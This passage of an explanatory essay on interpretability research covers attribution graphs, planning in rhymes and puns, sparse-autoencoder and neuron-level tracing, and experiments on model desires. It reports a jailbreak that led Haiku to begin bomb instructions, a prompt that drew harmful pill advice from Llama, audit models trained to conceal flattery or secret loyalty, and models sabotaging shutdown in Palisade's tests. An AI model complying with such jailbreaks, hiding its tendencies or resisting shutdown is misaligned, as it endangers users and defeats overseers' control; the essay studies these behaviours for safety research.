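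Hanna and Ameisen found less planning in couplets. When they changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the largest model switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, a fair rate given that it normally rhymed only 60% of the time. The words before the rhyme changed too, but they led up to the new rhyme no better than the original words did. In the graphs, the model usually wrote most of the second line with little preparation for the rhyme. Near the end, it detected that the line was about to finish, and attention brought the rhyme sound forward from the first line. A few graphs contained a plan for a short phrase, such as a feature for "night" that was active before the model wrote "in the night".

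Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, asked where the rhyme information is when the model uses it. They studied 14 models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. In the largest model of each family, a probe could predict the coming rhyme much better from activations at the line break than from activations a few words later. To test whether the models used that information, they transplanted activations from a run in which the first line ended, for instance, in "dread" instead of "doom".

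Transplanting activity at the line break, in all layers, gave Gemma-3 27B the new rhyme 67% of the time, but worked at most 7% of the time in the other 13 models. In all of those 13 except the smallest Qwen models, transplanting at the rhyming word itself worked much better, so they were still getting the sound from there. In Gemma-3 27B, the information moved from the rhyming word to the line break around layer 30, and Ma and Rui traced most of this transfer to five attention heads. The other models illustrate Bau's distinction between what a network contains and what it uses. A probe at the line break could suggest they had a plan there, even though the information it read had almost no effect on the rhyme.

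Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from what they count as planning. Maar and colleagues steered each model where steering worked best, which for most models was at the last word of the first line. Changing the sound stored there is like changing the first line itself, and a model that improvises would also end on the new rhyme. Their evidence about the words between the two rhymes is harder to dismiss. They took second lines, removed the last word and the whole first line, and let the model finish them. All the models returned to the original rhyme more often than chance. The topic could explain some of this, since a first line that ends in "night" makes a second line about darkness and light more likely, whether or not the model has chosen a rhyme.

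Models seem to prepare for the next few words fairly often and for a whole line much less often. Within the Qwen family, larger models do this more, but size isn't the only factor, because Llama 3.1 70B didn't use the line break and the smaller Gemma-3 27B did. Training may also matter. Hanna and Ameisen point out that in ordinary training, the text supplies the correct "an" even if the model would have written "a", so the model never has to continue from the wrong word when it prepares badly. Models that learn from text they write themselves, as many newer ones partly do, may be under more pressure to plan.

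The scarecrow joke would be a poor test of planning if the model were given the question and had only to supply the punchline, because the opening words, "Because he was", suit almost any answer. A better test would be to ask the model for a joke and trace how it chose the word "scarecrow" in the question. If features for "outstanding in his field" were already active and helped to select the scarecrow, the model was working backwards from the punchline. If suppressing those features left the question unchanged, the model may have been reciting the joke from the beginning or may have found the punchline later.

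### Associations that get in the way

A trace should also reveal unwanted influences. In a small Llama model that Transluce studied, suppressing neurons associated with dates and Bible verses corrected the model's mistake of ranking 9.11 above 9.9. Those neurons were therefore a cause of the mistake, but not necessarily the main one.

Suppose the model's knowledge of decimals pushed towards 9.9 with a strength of 3. Dates and verses pushed towards 9.11 with a strength of 1.5, and a tendency to treat longer numbers as bigger added 2. The wrong answer would win by 3.5 to 3. Removing the dates and verses would correct it, but so would removing the tendency to treat longer numbers as bigger, which contributed more. Transluce traced the error directly to the model's neurons, without a transcoder. Hanna and Ameisen cite later work suggesting that researchers can trace whole circuits through neurons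 as well.

Anthropic's researchers found a different kind of unwanted influence in a prompt that tricked Haiku into starting to explain how to make a bomb. The prompt had the model put together the initials of "Babies Outlive Mustard Block". Once Haiku had begun to answer, features for grammar and consistency pushed it to finish its sentence, and it refused only after that. Something similar may happen with the scarecrow joke. The phrase "outstanding in his" could be familiar enough to produce "field" even if no part of the model still represents a scarecrow or a joke.

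Sometimes the important influence on an output is one that suppresses something else. According to Anthropic, Haiku's default is to respond that it doesn't have enough information to answer. When a question is about someone familiar to the model, such as Michael Jordan, features for familiar people suppress this default. Haiku declined to answer a question about the unfamiliar name "Michael Batkin". But when the researchers switched on the features for a known answer, it responded quite consistently that Batkin plays chess. The same error can occur without intervention if a name is familiar to the model but the model has no other information about the person.

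A standard attribution graph would leave out part of this explanation, because it includes only active features and the suppressed default is inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found the default by comparing prompts about known and unknown people. The joke calls for the same approach, since the model says the scarecrow won a prize for being "outstanding in his field" instead of giving a sensible answer, such as that he kept the most crows off the wheat. To find out what suppressed the sensible answer, a researcher could compare the joke with a prompt that asks seriously why a farmer's scarecrow won a prize.

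### Has anyone traced a joke?

Nobody seems to have published a trace of this kind for a pun or a joke. Most research on humour in language models examines their output. For example, *A good pun is its own reword* (2024) tests whether models can recognise, explain and write puns.

*Can Pre-trained Language Models Understand Chinese Humor?* (2024) comes closest to looking inside a model. It studied older models that classify text, using saliency maps, which highlight the words that most affected a model's judgement. Before the models were trained on humour, their judgements were close to arbitrary. For the scarecrow joke, a saliency map might highlight "scarecrow" and "award", but it wouldn't show how the model got from those words to its judgement. Classifying a joke is also a different task from producing one.

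Tracing tools are available, so a shortage of them doesn't explain the lack of a trace. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library for making attribution graphs of models with public weights, and Neuronpedia lets people explore the graphs in a browser. Hanna and Ameisen estimate that all their experiments would take about a day on one high-end graphics processor.

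A researcher could start by giving such a model the scarecrow question and making a graph for the word "outstanding". If the model composes the pun, the graph should show one route from "award" through features for excellence and another from "scarecrow" through features for fields. If it recites the joke, the main route should run from the wording of the question to features for this particular joke, like the neuron in Llama that may respond to the punchline about the two-tired bicycle. The graph could also show both, as it did for Dallas. The researcher could then replace the field features with features for the sea, as Lindsey and colleagues replaced Texas with California. This would help to show which route matters, because the model should stop answering "outstanding" if it relies on the double meaning but not if it is reciting.

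Timing would matter too, because features for standing outdoors might become active only after the model has written "outstanding". In that case, the model would have produced the word as praise or from memory. To show that it produced the word for the pun, researchers would have to find that both meanings were active before the word was written and that both raised its probability.

Each token in the punchline needs its own graph. In *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) dealt with long written reasoning by choosing a few tokens in each sentence, favouring those where the model was uncertain and where a different token would have changed what followed. In the punchline, "outstanding" is the obvious token to trace. But ranking features by their contribution won't always find the ones that control the word.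 When Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *WASD*, held the top few features fixed in Gemma-2 2B, the output survived changes to the prompt only 31% to 50% of the time.

A graph for "outstanding" would also do little to explain why the model joked. Hanna and Ameisen suggest a way to approach such questions. Researchers can trace back from any direction in the activations, including one that represents a general kind of action, such as refusing a request. For the joke, they would first need to find a direction that distinguishes joking from answering seriously, and check that changing it changes what the model does. They could then trace what raised it. This might be a request for something funny, or just the opening words "Why did the", which begin many jokes.

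## Tests of whether the traces are true and complete

An attribution graph can omit important causes and include irrelevant ones. We can't tell how often this happens from the published traces of rhymes, sums and capitals, because Lindsey and colleagues chose them from the quarter or so of their graphs that they found satisfying. Researchers from five organisations have since replicated and extended the method, with results on Neuronpedia. Other teams have measured particular weaknesses.

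### How much the graphs leave out

A graph's error terms represent whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. In the invented example of a feature that promotes "outstanding", they supplied 18% of the influence. This loss repeats at every step back towards the prompt. If errors supply 18% each time, the named causes account for 82% of the influence after one step, 67% after two and 55% after three. Traces of long chains of reasoning are therefore likely to have the largest gaps.

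Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated how much worse a model performs when a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction replaces its real activations at a single point. The altered model usually predicted text only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Tracing a circuit requires sparse autoencoders at several points, which could reduce performance further. Bushnaq also warned that the usual scores make the damage look small, because loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, gets harder to reduce as training goes on. A rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is therefore much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0. Nanda replied that converting loss into computation reliably is difficult, and guessed that sparse autoencoders could be useful anyway.

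Attribution graphs avoid this damage on the prompt under study by adding the errors back in, but the errors remain unexplained. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that over the past year Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from trying to understand networks fully towards research that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months.

### Why attention goes where it does

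The first graphs held attention fixed, so they couldn't show why the model took information from "award" when forming the punchline. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) added this explanation in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*.

Their method uses the fact that attention depends on how well a query matches a key. Each active feature at the later token adds something to the query, and each active feature at the earlier token adds something to the key. The match is therefore a sum with one term for every pair of features. Here is an invented example, with the features at "Because he was" in the rows and those at "award" in the columns:

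| | Excellence | Public event |
|---|---|---|
| Praise is due | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| A reason is due | 0.5 | −0.2 |

The four terms add up to a match of 3. If the only competing token has a match of 1, "award" supplies 80% of the information, calculated with powers of two as before. Without the pair "praise is due" and "excellence", the match falls to 0.5 and the share to about 41%. In the earlier example, a drop of that size was enough to keep the "outstanding" feature inactive. The share also depends on the competing token, so a full explanation has to cover tokens that supplied little information.

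The number of query-key feature pairs grows quickly. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026), a personal project on GPT-2, describes the queries and keys at each token with about 10 to 20 active features each. That makes 100 to 400 pairs for one head and two tokens, and the smallest GPT-2 has 144 heads. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the problem by looking for a few readable components of the queries and keys that produce high attention when they align.

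### Dictionaries that disagree, and features in untrained networks

In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained several sparse autoencoders on the same part of Llama 3 8B with the same data, changing only the random starting point. When each autoencoder's dictionary had about 131,000 features, only 30% of the features were shared across the autoencoders. They concluded that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up a model's activity but not a list of the features the model actually uses.

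Dictionaries differ partly in how finely they divide concepts. One might have a single feature for excellence where another has separate features for prizes and praise, and a trace could be sound with either. Absorption is a more serious problem. A feature for words that start with S may stay inactive at "scarecrow" because the scarecrow feature already covers that case. A graph would then show no role for the first letter, even if the model had used it. Interventions on the original model offer some protection. When replacing the Texas features with California features changes the model's answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento", that result remains valid even if another dictionary would have divided Texas differently.

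Features that look meaningful can also appear where there is nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity predicted the emotional situations. It had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by chance. Searching Haiku's dictionary of 30 million features carries the same risk. If one feature in a million happened to correlate with puns, a search would find 30.

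In 2025 Heap and colleagues ran the equivalent of the salmon experiment on language models. They trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights, and the resulting features scored about as well for interpretability as those from trained models. Even a random network turns the same word into similar activity each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature for "scarecrow" in it. A readable feature is therefore no evidence that the model learned anything. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends treating explanations as statistical estimates, with stated uncertainty, and testing them against explicit alternatives. For the joke, researchers could make the same graph in an untrained copy of the model and disregard any pattern that appears in both.

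### When other parts take over

The backup heads in GPT-2 small copy the right name when researchers switch off the heads that normally do it. In 2024 Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda looked for this kind of self-repair in ordinary text by removing single attention heads from models of several families and sizes. It was widespread but usually incomplete, varied a lot between prompts, and sometimes overcorrected.

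Part of the effect occurs without any backup, because a model divides its activity by its overall size before choosing a word. Suppose head A contributes 3 towards "outstanding", head B contributes 1, and everything else amounts to 3 in an unrelated direction. The overall size is 5, since 4² + 3² = 5², and "outstanding" scores 4/5, or 0.8. Removing A leaves only B's 1 towards "outstanding", but it also shrinks the overall size to about 3.2, so the score is about 0.32 rather than the 0.2 it would be if the size had stayed at 5. The drop is therefore a fifth smaller, even though B's contribution hasn't changed.

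Researchers can separate these effects by removing A twice, once with all the later parts held at their original activity and once with those parts free to respond. The difference between the two results measures the self-repair. Attribution graphs have an advantage because they add up contributions in the undisturbed run, when a backup that responds only to damage is inactive. But tests of the graph still rely on interventions, so a weak effect may mean that the graph is wrong or that the model compensated.

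### Are neurons good enough after all?

Several of these problems come from the dictionaries, so some researchers have returned to studying neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared neurons with dictionaries in Llama 3.1 8B. The model had to choose the correct verb form, such as "have" rather than "has" after "The secretaries near the cars".

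They scored each circuit by freezing everything outside it at its average activity:

faithfulness = (circuit − baseline) / (full model − baseline)

Each term is the strength of the model's preference for the right verb, and the baseline is that preference with everything frozen. If the preference for "have" is 5 in the full model, 4.8 in the circuit and 1 at baseline, faithfulness is (4.8 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.95. They also froze the circuit and let the rest run. In that test, a score near zero means that the circuit left out little of importance.

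About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both tests, which is about as few as the number of sparse autoencoder features needed. Earlier comparisons had favoured features for two reasons. They measured the neurons' output after the model had mixed it together, which made circuits about 100 times larger, and they used a noisier method to estimate each part's contribution. Neurons also have the advantage of leaving no error term, because they are the model's own parts.

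This is strong evidence that a trace can be short without a dictionary. It doesn't show that people can interpret the 200 neurons, and choosing between "have" and "has" is a simple task. But Arora and colleagues also traced how the model answered the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found small groups of neurons for the intermediate steps. Changing these groups changed the answer.

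Whether people can interpret single neurons is more disputed. Nick Cammarata, who helped to popularise the view that they mostly can't while at OpenAI and now works at the start-up Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they mostly can. A famous neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responded to both cats and cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks it detected a V shape that both have. In another famous case, a car feature seemed to be stored across unrelated dog neurons for later parts of the model to recover, but he found that no later part read the combination. He also retrained the model with newer design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. In the last layer, where he had once found almost no interpretable neurons, 99% to 100% were now easy to interpret.

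Cammarata reports a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B. He treated the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately and estimated that about 90% of these sides have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He thinks most of the apparent mixtures grew from one starting point. One neuron, for example, first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

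In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion study from Goodfire, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran firmer tests on a newer Qwen model. Silencing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations for each input raised the loss by only 2.9%, although Bushnaq's warning about small changes in loss also applies here. Given a written description of a neuron, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, but the comparison passages were random text, which is easier to rule out than text on a similar subject. A harder test used the descriptions to simulate neurons token by token, and the simulations repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neurons. AI agents also used the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

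In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written under Anthropic's fellows programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) look at what a neuron adds to the output as well as what makes it fire. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the authorship of one of the Gospels, but adds "John" in both cases. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent related concepts. The knowledge that scarecrows stand in fields may therefore be spread over neurons for farms, crops and birds, each of which can be interpreted. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), neurons steered models about as well as trained methods but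 usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers.

Critics question how much follows from this. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings are understood. Nanda also disputes the claim, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026). In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises the Goodfire work but notes that interpretability was meant to explain and predict behaviour in unexpected situations. A description that fits a neuron on ordinary text may fail in those situations. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and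 Interpretability* found that directions across many neurons explained AlexNet, an older image model, better than single neurons did, though Cammarata could reply that newer designs are cleaner.

Cammarata and Hilton can both be largely right, because it's possible to know what each neuron mainly does without knowing how the neurons work together. The Alignment Research Center could explain five of the 16 neurons in its small network but couldn't use those explanations to estimate the network's accuracy. Some of the disagreement is also about words. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists several tests for whether a unit has a single meaning, including whether it fires on similar inputs, has a short description or plays one causal role. The "John" neuron arguably plays one causal role even though the inputs it fires on aren't similar.

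*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that a neuron with two meanings doesn't prove superposition. If two neurons represent "scarecrow" as (1, 1) and "award" as (1, −1), each neuron responds to both concepts. This isn't superposition, because there are as many neurons as concepts and the two patterns don't interfere.

For a single joke, neurons look like a good way to get a complete trace, though features may still be easier to read where several neurons work together. But a neuron that adds "outstanding" might, like the "John" neuron, respond to more than one meaning. If it added the word both for excellence and for standing outdoors, its output alone would not show whether the model was making a pun.

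### Automatic labels

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) estimates that grouping and naming the parts of a full graph by hand can take one to two hours. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automated the whole process for circuits of neurons.

ADAG records how much each word of the prompt contributed to each neuron's activation, and how much the neuron raised or lowered each likely answer. It then groups neurons that are similar in both respects. To do this, it combines the two similarities with a harmonic mean, which is low if either one is low. Similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.18, while their ordinary average is 0.5. This separates neurons that respond to the same words but have opposite effects on the answer.

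One language model then writes candidate labels for each group. A second model sees a label but not the real scores, and predicts which words activate the group or which answers the group makes more likely. The label's grade is the correlation between the predicted and real scores. On eight groups from the Dallas circuit, automatic labels averaged 0.77 for inputs and 0.81 for outputs, compared with 0.78 and 0.65 for an expert's labels. The results of interventions broadly agreed with the labels. For example, switching off a group called "Dallas Texas" cut the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7%.

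In a simpler approach, Patel and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini short descriptions of the features in graphs of Gemma-2 2B and asked it to group them, which cost between 3 and 61 cents a graph. To grade a group, they had another model read its description and try to pick the one feature that belonged to it from a list of ten. The model succeeded 67% of the time for groups made by people, 81% to 83% for automatic groups of similar size, and 22% for random groups. When the model had to recognise text that activated a group, the human and automatic groups scored about the same.

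On 100 questions like the one about Dallas, the method found a group for the intermediate place 97 times. Suppressing these groups made the right answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely. But the researchers knew what to look for in these questions. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs for snippets from Wikipedia, had a model choose the ten most interesting, and found two of those worth presenting. In one, river features were active before Gemma completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Gemma then wrote "of the Flathead River". This may be a case of planning, or the river features may simply reflect that many rivers have names like "North Fork".

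*Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* describes a third method. Its developers have tried it only on short factual prompts, and it does not yet cover attention.

### Does a correct label explain anything?

A label can predict when a group of neurons is active and still mislead about what the group does. The best evidence comes from ADAG's analysis of a trick prompt that sometimes made Llama 3.1 8B tell a hurried user to take several leftover pills at once. Arora and colleagues switched off groups of neurons or doubled their activity, and measured how often the model gave harmful advice. Without these changes, it did so 28% of the time.

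| Automatic label | Harmful advice with the group off | With the group doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| Medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 0% | 52% |

The first group behaved as its label suggests, and the second showed that the word "ridiculous" in the prompt was an important trigger. But switching off "medication safety deflection" removed the harmful advice, and switching off "unsafe pill advice framing" made it more common, the opposite of what their names suggest. Arora and colleagues think the last group is mainly involved in following instructions in general. A researcher who read the labels without running the interventions would have got several of these causes wrong.

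Labels can also be true but too coarse. When Patel and colleagues applied their method to arithmetic, the labels didn't capture the known structure of the calculation. "Addition" may be an accurate label for a group that helps to add 36 and 59, but it doesn't show the two separate routes by which Haiku reaches 95.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanations to be causal and open to refutation. A label meets that standard only if it comes with a claim about how the group affects other parts. For example, the label "wordplay" for a group that is active before "outstanding" might mean that the group detects a question with two readings, searches for a phrase that fits both, or recognises a familiar joke. Each of these claims would predict a different result if a researcher switched the group off and asked about a cow instead of a scarecrow.

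## Experiments on what a system wants

A group of neurons accurately labelled "making people laugh" could be active because the model is trying to amuse someone, summarising a comedian's memoir, or explaining why nobody laughed at a user's wedding speech. The group would help explain why the model told the scarecrow joke only if the model was trying to amuse someone.

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers points out that a list of a system's active concepts doesn't show what proposition they form or what attitude the system takes toward it. If the concepts of killing and of people are both active, the system might be representing an order to kill people or a rule against it. Even if we know the proposition, we can't tell from that alone whether the system wants it to be true, believes it, or is supposing it for the sake of argument.

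Beliefs are easier to find than desires because researchers can check them against the world. In one experiment that Chalmers discusses, researchers trained probes to read the positions of pieces in the board game Othello from a network's activations. They knew whether there was a black piece on square e4, so they could tell when a probe was right. When they changed the activations to match a white piece there, the network made moves that suited the changed position. Researchers can't check a desire against a board in this way. To train a probe for one, they would need to know already when the system wanted something, which is what they are trying to find out.

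Features that track behaviour don't solve this problem, because they needn't represent goals. Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, has a feature that is active when the model flatters people, but as Chalmers notes, a system can flatter people without having the concept of flattery.

### Three tests for a desire

The working definition of a desire suggests three tests. The state should favour the same outcome in varied situations, it should fade once the system reaches that outcome, and altering the state should change the system's choices.

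If a state in a model is a desire to amuse the listener, it should lead to different jokes for different listeners, and it should weaken when the listener laughs but not when they look puzzled. Weakening it artificially should make the model answer the scarecrow question seriously, but the model should still know that scarecrows stand in fields. A mere representation of amusement need not weaken when the listener laughs, and a habit of making puns would continue whether or not they laughed.

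The second test doesn't suit wants that are never completed, such as wanting to be honest. The tests are also easy enough for a thermostat to pass. A thermostat set to 20 degrees turns the heating on whether the room is cold because of the weather or an open window, turns it off at 20 degrees, and behaves differently if someone moves the dial. Chalmers accepts that thermostats have goals in a thin sense, and suggests using that sense for AI, so that researchers can study goals without first settling whether AI systems have minds. But a person who wants to be warm can also put on a jumper, whereas a thermostat can only turn on the heating.

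### Logging desires, or reading them off behaviour

Chalmers proposes a long-term project called thought logging, in which a second system would list an AI's beliefs, desires and other attitudes as the AI works. In his example of a chess program, the log records the goal of winning, an 80% confidence that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and finally the move. For the scarecrow joke, the log might record a goal that the listener laughs, a judgement that "outstanding in his field" will probably work, and a decision to say it. Chalmers would ideally also include the reasons that link the entries and the mechanisms behind each one, which would come close to the explanation people want.

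No existing method can produce such a log. Sparse autoencoders find concepts but don't show how those concepts combine into propositions, let alone whether the system wants those propositions to be true. The log also couldn't be complete, because anything that believes it is raining arguably also believes that it is raining or snowing, and so on without end. Chalmers suggests logging only the attitudes that are active or important. He says lasting desires would be in a network's weights, and only active ones would show up in its activations.

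A rival view, associated with the philosophers Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, is that desires are patterns in behaviour. On this view, a system wants something if describing it as wanting that thing explains and predicts its behaviour well enough. There are good reasons for this view. People recognised one another's wants long before anyone knew what neurons did, and a creature with completely different insides could presumably want things too. There may then be no particular neurons that hold a want, just as no single player holds a football team's tendency to attack down the left. The Sokoban network may be an example, since it usually took the shorter route without recording any route's length.

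The same actions often fit several wants, so behaviour alone may not show which one a system has. Researchers can test more situations, since different wants would lead to different actions in some of them, but they can't test every situation. Looking inside the system might reveal a want before the situation that triggers it comes up. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, by Goldstein and Levinstein, considers both internal representations and dispositions to act.

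The two views are also closer than they appear, because Chalmers doesn't require each desire to have its own part of the network. A log could list a desire that depends on the whole network. But then it might be impossible to meet the first requirement of a trace, which is to name the neurons that carried the desire to amuse, even if the speaker really did want to amuse someone.

### An agent that ran to cheese, or to the corner

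An early attempt to find a goal inside a network shows how easily a want can be confused with a belief. Other researchers had trained an agent, a network with 3.5 million weights, to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 area at the top right, so the agent's behaviour fitted either a goal of reaching the cheese or one of reaching the corner. When the cheese could be anywhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes ignored it and headed for the corner.

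Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and the corner split. Using three distances, they predicted whether the agent would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after they accounted for the number of steps, so cheese just behind a wall attracted the agent more than its path length would suggest. This would be unexpected if the agent's only goal were to reach cheese efficiently.

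Halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels tracked the cheese's location. Mini and colleagues replaced the activity in these channels with activity from another maze. When the cheese was somewhere else in that maze, the agent's most likely move at the split changed 40% of the time, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. They could often send the agent to a new location by changing one of the 32,768 activations. But moving the real cheese worked better than editing all 11 channels, so the network must have had other ways of tracking it.

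Mini and colleagues also measured how the network's activity differed between a maze with cheese and the same maze without it. Subtracting this difference made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese. Adding it had no effect, although it should have made the agent more likely to go for the cheese if the difference represented the strength of a desire. Subtracting it often had the same effect as stopping the network from seeing the cheese.

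The experiment therefore found a concept of the cheese's location, which the agent used to pursue a goal. Editing it was more like misleading the agent about where the cheese was than like changing what it wanted. The agent's attraction to the cheese must depend on how later parts of the network turn a location into moves. The second test was not possible either, because each game ended when the agent reached the cheese.

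### Preferences between tasks

If researchers have no independent record of what a model wants, they can use its choices instead. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, offered two language models pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000 and let them choose which to do. From these choices they calculated a score for each task, higher for tasks the model tended to pick. They then trained a probe to predict the score from the model's activations after it had read the task:

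predicted score = w · x + b

Here x is the list of activations, b is a constant, and w is a direction in the activations, which Gilg and colleagues call the preference vector. On new tasks, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.87 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 for Qwen-3.5-122B. The correlations were only slightly lower for topics they had left out of the probe's training.

The probe might only have learned which kinds of task the models usually like. To check, Gilg and colleagues compared it with a similar probe trained on a separate model that encodes what a text is about. With Gemma's normal character, both probes rated harmless tasks above harmful ones. When a prompt told Gemma to play an evil character, the preference vector rated harmful tasks higher, but the comparison probe still rated harmless ones higher. After the instruction "you adore cheese", the preference vector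 also gave higher scores to tasks about cheese, matching the model's new choices.

Gilg and colleagues steered Gemma by adding the vector to its activations at the words of one task and subtracting it at the words of the other. The chance that Gemma chose a given task went from about 1% to about 99%, depending on which task had the vector added. A random vector of the same size had no effect.

This comes closer to finding a desire than the maze experiment did. The vector tracks what the model favours across many tasks and controls its choices, but Gilg and colleagues did not test whether a preference fades as it is satisfied. They could, for example, let the model write five poems in a row and see whether the score for a sixth falls. They also had the model choose between ready-made tasks, which is simpler than finding different ways to reach one outcome.

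The vector may represent something broader than preference, since it also distinguishes true statements from false ones. The character's tastes also seem to come from elsewhere. The vector found with Gemma's normal character predicted and controlled the choices of other characters too, including the evil one, although the predictions were weaker. This suggests that it represents how much the current character favours something, whatever that character's tastes are. If its value were high for the scarecrow joke, we would know that the model favoured telling the joke but not why.

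### Searching for behaviours that researchers have hidden

Researchers rarely know what a model wants, so it is hard to check whether a method has found the right answer. One solution is to train a tendency into a model and see whether an investigator who doesn't know about it can find it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B. They gave each model one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country, and trained it not to confess.

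The investigator was another AI, Claude Haiku 4.5, which questioned each model and then made ten guesses. With ordinary conversation alone, one of the ten was right 35.5% of the time. The most useful extra tool, in which another model wrote many varied text openings for the target model to continue, raised the success rate to 58.0%. Looking inside the model helped less. Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit, and steering the model towards honesty reduced success to 22.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could uncover good evidence without helping, because the investigator used it too little, couldn't distinguish the evidence from noise or didn't see what the evidence implied.

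Success also depended on how the models had learned their behaviour. Some were trained on conversations that demonstrated it, and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. The models trained on documents were easier to investigate, and the best tool worked on them more than 80% of the time. One reason may be that they had learned a description of themselves, which an investigator can get them to repeat. If so, the investigator has found the model's belief about itself rather than a want.

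An investigator who correctly guesses a model's tendency still has not identified the part of the network that produces it. A secret loyalty to a country could well be a desire if it leads the model to give slanted advice in one conversation and withhold information in another, while flattery could just be a habit. To tell whether a tendency is a desire or a habit, the investigator would have to test whether the model changes its methods to reach the same outcome.

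### Did the models want to survive?

The nonprofit Palisade Research gave language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next one would shut them down. Some models sabotaged the shutdown, which looked like a desire to survive. In 2025 Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* tested another explanation. The models had conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and it may have been unclear which took priority.

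The researchers ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each of several versions. They counted a run as compliant only if the model requested the next problem immediately, so a run in which it looked around first and then complied counted as a failure.

| Version | Complied |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Clear statement that shutdown comes before everything else | 100% |
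| The same, with a warning that the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

The clearer instructions also worked every time on two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini. Google DeepMind concluded that the resistance came from ambiguous instructions. The last row is in effect the second test for a desire. A model that wanted to survive would have as much reason to resist after finishing the maths as before, but these models stopped resisting once they had finished, as a model that wanted to finish the maths would. The study therefore found a misunderstanding about priorities, combined with a goal of completing the task.

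A model that obeys a clear order may still have a weak desire to survive, just as a person who waits to eat when asked may still be hungry. In 89% of the cases where Gemini had received the advance instruction and still didn't comply, it considered whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge. If a model doesn't believe a threat, its behavior reveals little about how it would respond to a real one.

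One reader objected that "ambiguity" misses the point. The reader thought the models had inferred that avoiding shutdown would help with their task but gave more weight to explicit instructions. As models pursue longer tasks, that reasoning could apply to many more situations than developers can cover with instructions. One of the researchers replied that avoiding shutdown to complete an assigned task is different from a general drive to survive, for which the results gave no evidence. Both accept that the models resisted in order to finish the task, and they disagree mostly about what to expect from future models.

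Palisade's own clearer instructions reduced the models' resistance to shutdown but didn't eliminate it. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* covers more than 100,000 trials with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4. Surprisingly, the models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers usually put standing instructions.

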